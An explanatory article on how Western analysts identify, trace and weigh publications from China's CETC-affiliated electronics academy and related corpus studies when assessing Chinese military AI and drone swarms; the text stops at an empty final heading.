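# How Western analysts use China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology sources on military AI

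## Identifying the academy and its publications

The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT) is a research institute in western Beijing that designs large electronic and information systems, many of them for the Chinese military. It belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company. The academy publishes a technical journal, its engineers file patents and talk to reporters, and it contributed to CETC's public flights of drone swarms. Western analysts of Chinese military artificial intelligence (AI) cite all of this, partly because the military itself discloses little.

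That military is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes the navy and air force and belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the state. CETC and the academy supply the PLA but are not part of it, and the academy's engineers have no command authority. The distinction is easy to lose because the academy describes itself in military language. Its recruitment notice for 2017 graduates, issued under its long Chinese name as 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院 (2016), praises staff for keeping the mission of "strengthening the army" firmly in mind.

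### The academy's place in CETC

The Chinese government created CETC in March 2002 by merging research institutes and companies from the Ministry of Information Industry. CERNET's *China Reshapes Research Institutes on Electronics* (2002) lists 46 institutes and 26 companies at the founding. *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation*, a later profile on the government's Belt and Road Portal, lists 58 member units and 140,493 employees, and includes CETC among the ten military industry groups under direct central control. Luce's *A Model Company* (2012) calls those ten groups "conglomerate-bureaucracies", which is about right for a firm that grew out of a ministry. CETC has since absorbed the telecommunications company Potevio, and Grevatt's *China's CETC absorbs defence IT rival* reports that the merger took its annual revenue past $50 billion.

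Many CETC institutes are known by number, and each has its own speciality. The 32nd, in Shanghai, opened in 1958 and works on computers, including military ones, according to China Daily's *The 32nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation* (2020). The 14th works on radar. The 52nd owns Hikvision, the maker of surveillance cameras.

The academy has a name instead of a number, and its role is broader. In its recruitment notice it calls itself the group's 总体研究院, roughly "overall systems institute". In the Chinese defence industry, such a unit designs the whole system and integrates parts that other institutes make. The notice lists strategy research on military electronics, the design and integration of large information systems, and electronics for aircraft. By 2016 the academy was more than 30 years old, which makes it well over a decade older than CETC. It had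 over a thousand staff, among them Wang Xiaomo, described in the notice as the father of China's early-warning aircraft. That year it sought 66 people with doctorates and 35 with master's degrees. The posts covered drone control, data mining, AI and military mapping, and one advertisement gave preference to military enthusiasts who knew foreign equipment.

The academy's strategy research gives its staff a professional reason to write not only about equipment such as radars but also about where military technology is heading. Writing of the second kind can look a lot like official military thinking.

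### One institute, several English names

The academy's usual Chinese name is 中国电子科学研究院, literally "China Electronic Science Research Institute". The official English name uses "Academy" instead of "Research Institute" and adds "Information Technology", which is not in the Chinese. A translator working only from the Chinese name will therefore almost never produce the official English one.

The English name is clear. OpenSanctions' *China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, a record compiled from US and Canadian government lists, uses that name and gives CAEIT as an alias. The record and the recruitment notice both give the address as 11 Shuangyuan Road, Beijing, and the academy's web address in the notice contains "caeit".

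The journal is 中国电子科学研究院学报. Oriprobe, a database vendor, lists it in English as *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*. The machine-translated description in the same entry calls the academy "Research Institute of China Electronics Science" in one line and "China Institute of Electronics" in another. The second name could lead readers to confuse the academy with 中国电子学会, a separate learned society whose English name is the Chinese Institute of Electronics.

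Careful human translators also vary in how they render these names. Analyst Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a widely read report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses two names for the academy and a third wording for its journal.

| Form | What it names | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 中国电子科学研究院 | The academy | Usual Chinese name; also in the journal's title |
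| 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院 | The academy | Its recruitment notice |
| 电科院 | The academy, for short | Its recruitment notice |
| China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT) | The academy | OpenSanctions |
| Electronics Studies Research Institute | The academy | Kania, appendix |
| CETC Electronics Science Research Institute | The academy | Kania, endnote |
| Journal of the Chinese Academy of Electronic Sciences | The journal | Kania, endnote |

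Searching Kania's report for the academy's official English name finds none of the three endnotes. Searching for "CAEIT" finds one, but only because the letters appear in a web link. Counting citations of the academy by English keyword would therefore give too low a total, probably by a lot.

Chinese characters work better, but 电科院 is also common shorthand for China's electric-power research institutes, so searches for the short form also return papers about electrical transformers. For the journal, numbers are safest. Its ISSN is 1673-5692, and its articles carry the code KJPL in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main database of Chinese academic journals. The letters don't abbreviate the present title, but they fit *keji pinglun*, "science and technology review", and the journal grew out of a periodical called *Electronic Science and Technology Review*.

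Readers can also use the code to correct a date. Kania dates the journal's article on cognitive radar to June 2016. The CNKI link in that endnote contains the digits 201606, which stand for the year and the issue number. The journal came out every two months, so issue 6 would be the December issue, and a reader who looked in the June issue would probably not find the article.

### Bodies and journals that look alike

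Readers are most likely to confuse the academy with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), because the English names share most of their words and the acronyms differ by a couple of letters. CAICT is a civilian body. New America's *Profile* (2018) describes it as the think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with significant regulatory roles. People in the industry still sometimes use its former name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, according to the same profile. CAICT's description of itself in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology* covers policy, testing and certification, with AI as one field among many.

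Western work on Chinese AI policy regularly cites CAICT's white papers, so both academies can appear in the same bibliography. A reader who confuses them may mistake a paper on industry standards for defence research, or a defence supplier's paper for civilian policy. Translation adds to the confusion, as when Kania lists a "China Information and Communications Research Institute" among the partners in a deep learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. This is probably a literal translation of CAICT's name, and the institute is unrelated to CETC's academy.

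CETC's numbered institutes are also easy to confuse. "A CETC institute" could mean any of several dozen organisations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau added CETC's 43rd and 58th institutes to its restricted list as separate entries (BIS 2022). A number alone does not identify an institute, because the PLA numbers its institutes too. Kania describes a patent for finding software vulnerabilities that belongs to the 54th Research Institute of the PLA's former General Staff Department, and in the next sentence a patent for detecting network intrusions that belongs to CETC's 54th Research Institute. The first is a military unit and the second is a company laboratory, so a note that says only "54th Institute" could refer to either.

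The journal also has a near-namesake, 电子与信息学报 (*Journal of Electronics & Information Technology*), which comes from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a department of the National Natural Science Foundation. Its author guide traces it back to 1979 (电子与信息学报, 2026). It has no connection with CETC's academy, though a shortened citation could easily suggest one.

### Who writes in the academy's journal

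Oriprobe lists the academy as the journal's organiser and the journal's own editorial office as its publisher. The entry is undated, but it names as supervising authority the Ministry of Information Industry, which ceased to exist in 2008, so some details may be out of date. The journal's stated subject is integrated electronic information systems, which in practice means linking radars, communications and command posts in one network. The stated scope does not mention AI, which the journal covers as one of several techniques for making such systems work.

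According to its description, the journal serves the academy's own research and staff training and gives specialists elsewhere in China a place to exchange work. (The machine translation calls the academy "our hospital" because 院 can mean either.) The journal therefore accepts papers from outside the academy.

Kania's radar citation seems to be an example of this. The endnote supports a sentence about CETC's 14th Research Institute. If the article's five authors worked there, the article is evidence about a radar institute, and the academy only published it. The affiliation line on the first page shows where they worked and is worth copying into the notes along with the title.

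Analysts can check an unfamiliar affiliation in a database kept by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). It covers nearly 100 civilian universities, 50 PLA institutions and 12 state-owned defence conglomerates, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*. The academy's staff also publish and speak elsewhere, so analysts need to check outside sources too. After finding little about swarms on the academy's website, Kania used conference proceedings to place the drone specialist Zhao Yanjie at the academy.

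### Intelligentization, doctrine and advertising

Intelligentization (智能化) is a central term in much of this literature. Chinese military writers use it for building AI into weapons, command and forces generally, as the stage after mechanization (engines and armour) and informatization (networks and sensors). Kania chose the awkward English partly to keep the parallel with informatization visible. But the Chinese word is also an ordinary adjective meaning "smart", which manufacturers apply to both drones and household devices. In a CETC brochure, it may refer to a theory of future war or mean that the product has some automation.

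Doctrine is the set of principles for fighting that a military has officially adopted, a narrower meaning than many readers give the word. In China, the Academy of Military Science formulates doctrine and directly supports the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In 2017 Kania found that several authoritative texts from the Academy of Military Science alluded to intelligentization, but that the PLA had no coherent, agreed set of ideas about AI in warfare. A supplier's article therefore could not have revealed PLA doctrine on AI at that time, because none existed.

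Military theory is argument about how wars will or should be fought. One example is a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College on a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. The PLA might adopt or ignore such an idea. Research, such as the radar paper, addresses a technical problem and does not commit any army to a course of action. Advertising aims to win customers, recruits or prestige. For example, Hikvision promotes its cameras to the PLA at defence exhibitions, and media coverage of a CETC drone flight in 2016 included a computer-generated sequence of a swarm diving onto a missile launcher.

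Most of what the academy publishes is research or advertising. Some is theory, because the academy also works on strategy. The academy's sales to the PLA do not make its publications doctrine, and analysts need separate evidence to show that a particular text carries official weight.

### The kinds of material and what each records

A journal article records what its authors calculated, simulated or argued, in a version their employer was willing to release. Chinese technical journals enforce the need for this approval. 系统工程与电子技术, a comparable journal, requires in its *投稿须知* (submission rules) a certificate from the secrecy office of the author's institution confirming that the paper contains no state or internal secrets. 电子与信息学报 also asks for proof of a secrecy review. A defence company's journal is probably no laxer. The open literature therefore leans towards work that somebody judged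 harmless to publish, and a gap in it does not mean that nobody is working on the subject.

Staff statements are looser sources because they record what one employee chose to tell a reporter, often at an event meant to impress. The language of publication helps indicate the intended audience. When a missile designer at another state company boasted of AI in future cruise missiles, Kania pointed out that the remarks had appeared in English and were therefore meant for Western readers. The same caution applies to Zhao Yanjie's statement that swarms would "change the rules of the game", which Kania took from an English-language report by Xinhua, the state news agency.

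Demonstrations at least involve hardware. CETC flew 67 fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. Those flights are good evidence that the company could fly that many aircraft in formation on a day it chose. They don't establish how the swarm would cope with jamming, how much of the flight followed a script, or whether the PLA wanted to buy it.

A patent records a date, an owner and a method, but the method need not work well or ever be built. Public patent searches also miss part of the academy's output, because China keeps defence patents out of the open register unless it declassifies them. In its notice, the academy (中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院) reports more than a hundred applications for "national and defence patents".

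Contracts and requests for proposal are unusually valuable because they come from the buyer's side. A contract records an agreement to pay for something. A request for proposal is a published notice in which the PLA describes what it wants suppliers to offer, sometimes before anyone knows whether it is feasible. The PLA Air Force's September 2017 announcement of a contest for intelligent drone swarms was a similar notice. It is evidence of military interest in swarms, which CETC test flights could not provide, but it does not show whether any entrant had a system worth buying.

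## Tracing a claim to its source in Battlefield Singularity

Kania's report has 335 endnotes, and very few of them concern CETC. The company does not appear anywhere in the chapter on Chinese military thinking (pages 12 to 19) or in pages 29 to 46, which cover command decisions, competition with the United States, recommendations and open questions. She mentions CETC when she describes a project, such as a drone flight, a laboratory or a patent.

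Tracing a claim in Battlefield Singularity means finding its endnote, finding the document it cites, and checking who is speaking, who they work for and what language they spoke in. This takes a few minutes per note, and it is worth doing because the speaker is sometimes not the person a hurried reader would assume.

### What the CETC material supports

| What Kania reports | Where her notes lead |
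|---|---|
| CETC flew 67 drones together in November 2016 | China Military Online (a PLA news site) and CETC's own website |
| CETC flew 119 drones in June 2017 | An English-language report by Xinhua |
| The 14th Institute has a laboratory working on cognitive radar | A page on a university website and the article in the academy's journal |
| The 54th Institute has a patent for detecting network intrusions | The title and date of a patent |
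| The 38th Institute is "likely" working on cognitive electronic warfare | A list of seminar participants and a general article on the subject |
| The PLA recorded training exercises with Hikvision cameras | An article on Hikvision's website |
| CETC formed a research partnership with the University of Technology Sydney | No source |

Most of these claims are modest enough for sources of this kind to support. For example, a company's website is a reasonable source for the claim that the company flew some drones. Several of the claims still need further checking.

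In Battlefield Singularity, Kania credits the laboratory of CETC's 14th Institute with research on cognitive radar, which adjusts its signals to its surroundings, for instance to avoid jamming. But the web address in her note belongs to Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which may be a partner in the laboratory. If so, some of the research is the university's and not CETC's.

The note citing the patent gives neither its number nor its owner. The patent's title refers to mobile ad hoc networks, which devices form among themselves without fixed base stations, so the patent is narrower than Kania's phrase "intrusion detection methods" suggests. A reader would have to look up the patent to confirm that it belongs to CETC's 54th Institute and not to the PLA's.

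Battlefield Singularity says in its main text that the 38th Institute is "likely" doing research on cognitive electronic warfare, which uses machine learning to work out how to jam unfamiliar enemy systems. In the appendix, it says the institute "may be" doing this research. The evidence is largely a seminar list, so "may be" is the better wording to quote.

The Hikvision claim comes from the seller, but Kania cites stronger evidence in the neighbouring note, a catalogue of security products certified for PLA use. This evidence is stronger because the military grants the certification, so a vendor can't simply claim it.

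### How the academy comes in

On page 23, Kania calls Zhao Yanjie a "CETC UAV [drone] expert" and does not mention the academy. She makes the connection in the appendix, on page 47, where she writes that the academy "has been instrumental" in CETC's development of swarms. She supports this with note 323, which relies on conference proceedings for Zhao's affiliation but does not name them.

The evidence is that one swarm specialist worked at the academy. The academy may well have been "instrumental", since its job is to design whole systems, but the note doesn't establish that. An analyst would need another source to say that the academy built the swarm.

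Battlefield Singularity cites the academy's journal once, in note 199. The cited article, on cognitive radar, is about resisting jamming. Readers can't learn how the PLA intends to fight from either the article or Zhao's affiliation.

### Who speaks for the military

For claims about military thinking, Kania relies on other sources. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted in March 2017 that AI would bring a profound military revolution. The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published an article under its own name in the Communist Party journal *Seeking Truth*, calling for the use of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. Most of the rest comes from the newspaper *PLA Daily*, its associated website, and *China Military Science*, a journal of the Academy of Military Science.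 Officers and teachers at military institutions usually wrote these pieces.

The Joint Staff Department's article is probably the best of these sources, because an institution signed it. Liu's office gives his remarks authority, but he made them as a delegate to the national legislature, and a news site reported them.

The notes also make the evidence look broader than it is. Five of them refer to one summary of a workshop held after the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and six more to one article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University. Both texts appeared in *China Military Science* in 2016, when interest in AlphaGo was at its height. Kania detects "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in the PLA, and she cites a more cautious article from September 2017 that warned that AI is not all-powerful.

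The idea in the report's title has an even narrower base. All four notes supporting the account of a battlefield "singularity" lead to a single article that Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on China Military Online. Chen argues, roughly, that AI and closer links between people and machines speed up decisions until commanders can no longer take part in each one. In Chen's account, commanders then move from being "in the loop", where they approve every action, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and keep the final authority. Machines do most of the fighting, while people plan and administer. Kania attributes this view to "certain PLA thinkers", although the notes cite only one author. She does add in a footnote that the PLA was unlikely to have a consensus on removing humans from decisions.

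Chen at least worked for the PLA, whereas nobody from CETC contributes to this part of the report. *Battlefield Singularity* is therefore weak support for the idea that the academy's writings reveal PLA doctrine, and Kania never claims that they do. A study that cites her for that idea has probably combined her separate discussions of CETC's projects and the officers' theories.

Some engineers at CETC may still know military plans very well. Kania describes a system in which military and civilian research overlap, and her example is Li Deyi, who was a PLA major general while he chaired the civilian Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. But an analyst has to show a military connection for the particular person, as Kania does for Li, and she offers nothing comparable for Zhao.

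Military sources have weaknesses too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University accepts that leaders' statements and official plans deserve attention, but calls high-level plans poor indicators of actual AI development. Praise in the official press is also publicity. Kania bases her claim that the PLA had made progress with AI in command systems on admiring profiles of Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology. The dates in their web links all fall between 28 and 30 December 2015, which looks a lot like a coordinated campaign. She warns that the profiles give few details of what the system could do.

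### Who said "OODA 2.0"?

In the chapter on military thinking, Kania quotes "one Chinese defense industry expert" on the importance of "information agility". A footnote adds the expert's view that war has entered an era of "OODA 2.0". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, which is the American colonel John Boyd's description of how people make decisions in combat. In version 2.0, machines gather and analyse much of the information, and AI is leading to version 3.0.

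Note 95 leads to People's Daily Online's *China expected to overtake West in future air operations with big data* (2017), which identifies the unnamed expert as Yang Wei, a fighter designer and deputy director of the science and technology commission at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC). AVIC is a state-owned aircraft maker separate from CETC, but a reader with CETC in mind could easily take the unnamed expert for a CETC engineer. Yang was speaking at a seminar attached to an exhibition on cooperation between the military and civilian industry.

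The news article calls him "a senior military expert", but he is an aircraft designer, so Kania's "defense industry expert" is more accurate. A later author who copied the article's wording would wrongly suggest that he speaks for the military.

The setting affects how much weight the remark deserves. Yang told an audience at an industry event that AI is where China can overtake others, because everyone begins from the same starting line. He may believe this, but a senior figure at an aircraft company would also want a military customer to believe it.

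According to People's Daily Online, Fu Shengjie, a chief engineer at the air force's equipment academy, also said at the seminar that big data could transform how commanders plan and decide. An analyst looking for an air force view should cite Fu, but only for this opinion. The article does not report that Fu endorsed "OODA 2.0" or that the air force had adopted it.

### Zhao's "rules of the game"

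The setting also matters for Zhao Yanjie's "rules of the game" remark, which comes from Xinhua's English-language report on the 119-drone flight. Kania warns about claims made in English when she discusses the missile designer in note 189, but she does not repeat the warning for Zhao.

A statement published in English can still be accurate, and one useful check is whether the speaker made the same point in Chinese. Zhao made part of his case in Chinese. Kania's July 2017 China Brief article, *Swarms at War*, cites an April 2017 item on the Chinese web portal Sohu in which Zhao praised swarms for spreading functions across many aircraft, surviving losses and costing little to operate. He was therefore promoting swarms to Chinese readers two months before the record flight. For the more dramatic phrase, Kania's notes cite only the English report.

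The phrase was also not new. Chen Hanghui's March 2016 article has "changing the rules of the game" in its title. Zhao may have picked up the language of military writers, or both men may have used a cliché. Either way, similar wording in a supplier's statement and an officer's article is poor evidence that the supplier revealed what the military thinks, because suppliers have good reason to talk like their customers.

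Kania's July article also contains the clearest case of a supplier's words being used to describe the PLA's views. One paragraph in China Brief opens by claiming that the PLA recognises the disruptive potential of swarms. The two people she then names are Zhao Yanjie and Zhao Jie, who headed a robotics expert group in a state research programme. She identifies neither as an officer. She cites the same Sohu item again as evidence that the PLA follows American swarm research closely.

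The conclusion is probably right, because *Battlefield Singularity* also cites PLA Daily and an Academy of Military Science textbook that predicts a growing role for unmanned systems. But the evidence from Zhao shows only that a CETC engineer saw military uses for his own product, so the textbook is a better source to cite for anyone reusing the paragraph.

### From a flight to a military capability

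An analyst who goes further and concludes from CETC's flights that the PLA has attack swarms, or soon will, is also assuming that the drones can find and hit targets and that the PLA trains units to use them. The doubts about jamming, scripting and sales apply here too.

Only descriptions support the claim that the drones coordinated among themselves. China Brief, citing CETC and China Military Online, reports "autonomous swarm control" and a communications network with no central point. Film of a formation cannot confirm this, because a well-scripted formation could look the same. The only evidence for the attack is the computer-generated sequence, which shows what its makers wanted viewers to imagine. The flights are not evidence of training either.

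Between July and November 2017, Kania's wording became more cautious in one respect and less cautious in another. In China Brief, she judged CETC's swarm work to be "the most advanced" in China. Battlefield Singularity called it the "most prominent", which is safer because public flights are good evidence of prominence. But where she had written in July that "such swarms" could be used for reconnaissance, strike and jamming, the later report described these as uses for "future PLA swarms". Both versions then give the same computer-generated sequence as an example, and the later one adds no evidence that CETC had sold its swarm to the PLA.

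Her one addition from the military side is an exhibit she saw at China's Military Museum in August 2017, which depicted a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. The exhibit is decent evidence that the PLA took the idea seriously, but not that it had the equipment.

The number of drones is a poor guide to capability. In early 2017 a private company flew 1,000 drones at an air show in Guangzhou, far more than CETC's 119, and Kania noted that the display's sophistication and its link to the military were unclear. The comparison is imperfect because CETC's records were for fixed-wing aircraft, but the same doubts apply to its flights. Records also have publicity value. According to China Brief, the Chinese tests seemed to deliberately follow American ones with larger numbers of drones, and Chinese state television announced the 67-drone flight as breaking a US military record.

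The best evidence about the PLA's position in 2016 is a set of guidelines for funding early-stage research, rather than the flights. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department issued the guidelines that August. China Brief reports that the topics included "bee swarm" drones, with work on self-organising networks, positioning and resistance to jamming. The PLA was therefore treating some of the hardest parts of a combat swarm as research problems three months before CETC's first record. This is evidence that the PLA was seriously interested in combat swarms but did not yet have the capability.

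### Kania's own cautions

Kania is more careful than many of the people who cite her. She writes that the PLA appeared to have no formal, official strategy for AI, and that "the PLA" in her report does not imply a unified leadership view, since technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. She considers it infeasible to judge how sophisticated the reported advances were without more technical detail, and calls her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

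The caution about strategy still applied in 2024. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published that year, reports that the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of the term remained purposefully vague. In 2024, as in 2017, a supplier's article might at most have resembled an internal draft, and outsiders could not have checked whether it did.

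Eight endnotes in *Battlefield Singularity* give no source and say only that sources are "available upon request". Six of them support claims about research that the PLA or its navy was funding, on subjects such as data links for swarms, automatic target recognition and decision aids for fighter pilots. These funding claims would be the most useful to verify, because they concern what the military, as the buyer, chose to pay for. Kania may have had good reasons for withholding the sources, such as protecting access to a website.

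The swarm funding claim in Kania's report has no public source, but her earlier article in China Brief partly fills the gap. It names the Equipment Development Department's guidelines and a national laboratory fund for very similar projects, and these may be the sources she withheld. A careful author would cite the guidelines directly and leave out any detail that only the withheld notes support.

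### CETC in the 2020 paper

Kania's later paper for the Brookings Institution, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), mentions CETC only once, in a note on a ranking of the world's largest arms producers. It doesn't mention the swarm flights, Zhao or the academy, and its examples come from makers of missiles, aircraft and ships. The paper is about weapons, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that Kania had changed her mind about the flights, but readers can't cite it as further support for claims about CETC's swarms.

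The paper is more useful for its warnings. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a system that fully matched the PLA's own dictionary definition of an "AI weapon". She noted that observers cannot readily tell autonomy from remote control by appearance alone, a limitation that applies to any film of a swarm. She also repeated, slightly more softly, her warning about the missile designer's English-language boast, and added that reports in Chinese state media may be intended to mislead.

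The paper's most useful detail about swarms is in a note on the air force's armed drones. The note cites a November 2019 announcement of the air force's second "Unmanned Warrior" challenge, the successor to the 2017 swarm contest. The repeated contest suggests that the air force's interest outlasted the publicity around CETC's records, and that two years after the 119-drone flight it was still looking at what different teams could offer.

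## Reading the journal literature in bulk and in translation

Kania read widely for her 2017 report, but her readers can't tell whether an article she cites was typical of Chinese writing at the time. Analysts who want to know what is typical do a corpus study, in which they set a rule for choosing texts, read every text that meets it, and report what the texts have in common. Academy and CETC authors appear in several such studies of military AI, usually under a collective label such as "Chinese experts".

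### How Bresnick built a corpus

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which Sam Bresnick wrote for CSET in June 2024, is the easiest example to follow because an appendix describes the search. Bresnick searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained one of seven pairs of keywords. Six pairs combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and the seventh combined "artificial intelligence" with "weapon".

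The contents of CNKI change, so Bresnick worked from a snapshot dated 30 March 2023. The snapshot included irrelevant articles, so Bresnick read every title and abstract, kept 130 articles on military AI, and read those in full. Fifty-nine of them discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology, and Bresnick logged the concerns, difficulties and recommendations in each.

Most of the keyword pairs concern nuclear deterrence and stability, which helps explain why most of the cited authors worry about strategic stability. The search could easily miss an engineering article on drone networks. Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they are a good guide to what the obstacles are but a poor one to how worried Chinese authors are in general. The other 71 articles, 55% of the corpus, did not discuss any.

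Anyone repeating the search should use the English column of the appendix, because both "nuclear weapons" rows in the Chinese column contain the word for deterrence (威慑) instead. It is unclear whether this error affected the search or only the table. The harm is probably small, since the word for "weapon" (武器) is part of the word for "nuclear weapon" (核武器), but a search using the Chinese column would miss some articles on nuclear weapons and machine learning.

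### Who wrote the 59 articles

| Authors | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PLA, including its universities and academies | 20 | 34% |
| Defence companies and their research organisations | 16 | 27% |
| Civilian universities | 12 | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 11 | 19% |

Only a third of the 59 articles are clearly by PLA authors. Eight of the 11 in the last row give no affiliation, but even if the PLA employed everyone who wrote those eight, its share would still be under half. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. Bresnick identified the publishers from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, so the publisher of any journal that matters to an argument is worth double-checking.

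### What the authors complain about

The complaints about data are the most specific. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that some military records exist only on paper and that staff seldom digitise them. Another article points out that China has not fought a war in over forty years and so lacks combat data for training AI. Exercises are less intense than combat, simulations are slow and expensive, and deception makes data from a real battle hard to label. Some authors want methods that learn from small samples, and others want help from commercial data firms.

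The vice chairman of an industry alliance writes that Chinese sensors are well behind the best foreign ones. Other authors complain about underwater sensors, or about the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. On testing, the authors say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that trials are expensive, and that China lacks common standards for them.

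Many authors also distrust the AI itself. They write that neural networks produce outputs without explanations and that an enemy can fool them with specially designed inputs. Some fear that unreliable systems could hit civilians or friendly troops, or could start or escalate a war. Most authors believe the United States is ahead.

Bresnick notes that the US military seems to have many of the same problems, so the complaints don't by themselves show that China is unusually weak. The problems concerning military data, good sensors, standards and testing may be more serious for China.

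When authors only recommended something, Bresnick took the recommendation as evidence of a shortcoming, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This inference makes sense for an officer but is riskier for a supplier, which has a reason to recommend more spending on its products whether or not the PLA has a problem. The sensor executive, for example, wants the state to fund sensor companies.

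Bresnick cautions that the cited authors' perceptions may be wrong, that those outside the PLA probably have limited access to sensitive work, and that those inside may not be free to discuss it. The report therefore "does not make any claims about the influence of the cited authors" within the PLA or the wider defence establishment, and citing it for what "the PLA believes" goes beyond what it claims.

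Bresnick also thinks the authors are unlikely to misrepresent technology on purpose, since they write for other Chinese specialists. That is probably right about outright deception, but some of those specialists may influence budgets, and an engineer who wants funding has a reason to make a gap sound large.

### Other studies, other rules

CSET had published a similar study by Ryan Fedasiuk in August 2020. It covers 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of enemy forces, and feared that it would make nuclear deterrence less stable. They also described shortages of data, computing power and technically literate personnel, much as the writers in Bresnick's study did later.

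Fedasiuk found that these authors tended to overestimate US military AI, compared with what was publicly known. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. Fedasiuk compares this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. If Chinese authors overrate the United States, their belief that China is behind is weak evidence that it is. They also often cited the perceived gap with the United States as a reason to invest more in intelligent weapons, which would benefit a company that sells them.

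In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (*International Affairs*, 2025), Jinghan Zeng used a simpler rule, selecting every article in CNKI with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in its title. This produced 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling over 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed them all and also used software to count words.

Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. Zeng concludes that Chinese authors treat the United States as both a benchmark and a model, and that they write more about catching up than about overtaking. The word counts support the first half better than the second, because they measure attention to the United States, not admiration for it. Zeng says the discussions offer insights into the military's official stance but do not represent it.

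*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian texts from January 2014 to October 2024. The Chinese material includes CNKI articles, books, websites that republish academic texts, and commentary from the PLA's newspaper. Puranen and Kukkola grouped the references to AI by theme and reduced them to six Chinese "core assumptions". These include the spread of unmanned weapons, the use of AI in command networks, and the idea that AI lets China leap from trailing to leading.

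That last idea is in some tension with Zeng's finding about catching up, although the authors Bresnick read both thought China was behind and hoped AI would put it ahead. Puranen and Kukkola also drew on *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University, which has more institutional authority than a journal article. Nobody could repeat their mixed selection, however, because they give neither search terms nor the total number of Chinese texts.

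The newest study is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. They reviewed over 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. They chose 16 journals by "snowballing", starting with a few and adding others as they came across them. Most of the research concerned "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

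| Study | Years covered | Texts | Treatment of industry authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | 2016–2020 | 58 articles | One of three groups merged as "experts" |
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | 130 articles, 59 of them on obstacles | Counted separately, then mostly merged |
| Zeng | 1988–2022 | 140 articles | Mentioned as a group but not counted |
| Puranen and Kukkola | 2014–2024 | Articles, books and commentary | No separate group |
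| Wang and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Over 100 articles and news pieces | Included in "PLA publications" |

Fedasiuk and Bresnick both report that Chinese authors worry a lot about escalation, whereas Wang and colleagues found little discussion of it and suggest that this may be a blind spot. Opinion could have changed between 2022 and 2024, but the selection rules alone could also produce this contrast. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability", while the 16 journals on RAND's list are mostly about engineering and computing. One article Bresnick cites on escalation is by PLA-affiliated authors and appeared in *Foreign Affairs Review*, which is not on that list. PLA authors may still be writing about escalation in similar journals.

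The studies agree, but they are also less independent of each other than they appear. Their dates overlap, and at least three drew on CNKI, so the same article can appear in more than one.

### Finding CETC and the academy in the endnotes

Bresnick cites two articles from the academy's journal. In one, from March 2022, Li Boxia and three co-authors discuss military uses of AI. In the other, from October 2021, Xie Jing and Zhang Ruijian survey American military work on networks and information technology. Together, the two articles appear in 15 of the report's 175 endnotes. Li's article appears in ten, and only two other articles appear in more.

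Authors who work for the academy are harder to count because the endnotes leave out affiliations. The appendix lists the most common affiliations, with four entries for the academy and five for a CETC laboratory that works on data links, the radio connections through which aircraft, ships and command posts exchange information. These figures must count authors, not articles, because the five industry institutes listed total 23 and industry wrote only 16 of the articles. The academy's four could be Li and the three co-authors, or Xie, Zhang and two others. The affiliation lines on the articles would identify them. CETC institutes with fewer authors would not have made the list, so nine is a minimum for CETC as a whole.

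Zeng cites one CETC author, Wang Li, whose 2017 article appears in five notes, more than any other Chinese article in the study. It came out in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), and none of the notes cites the academy's own journal. But Zeng cites only 14 of the 140 articles individually, so the other 126 could include more by CETC authors.

Li's article should be one of them, because its title contains both of Zeng's words. Zeng's rule excludes Xie and Zhang's article, whose title has "military" but not "intelligent", and a 2020 article on data links that Bresnick cites, whose title has "intelligent" but not "military". The academy's journal is not among the 16 that Wang and colleagues reviewed. A low count of academy articles in a study may therefore reflect the search more than how much the academy publishes.

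### What "Chinese experts" hides

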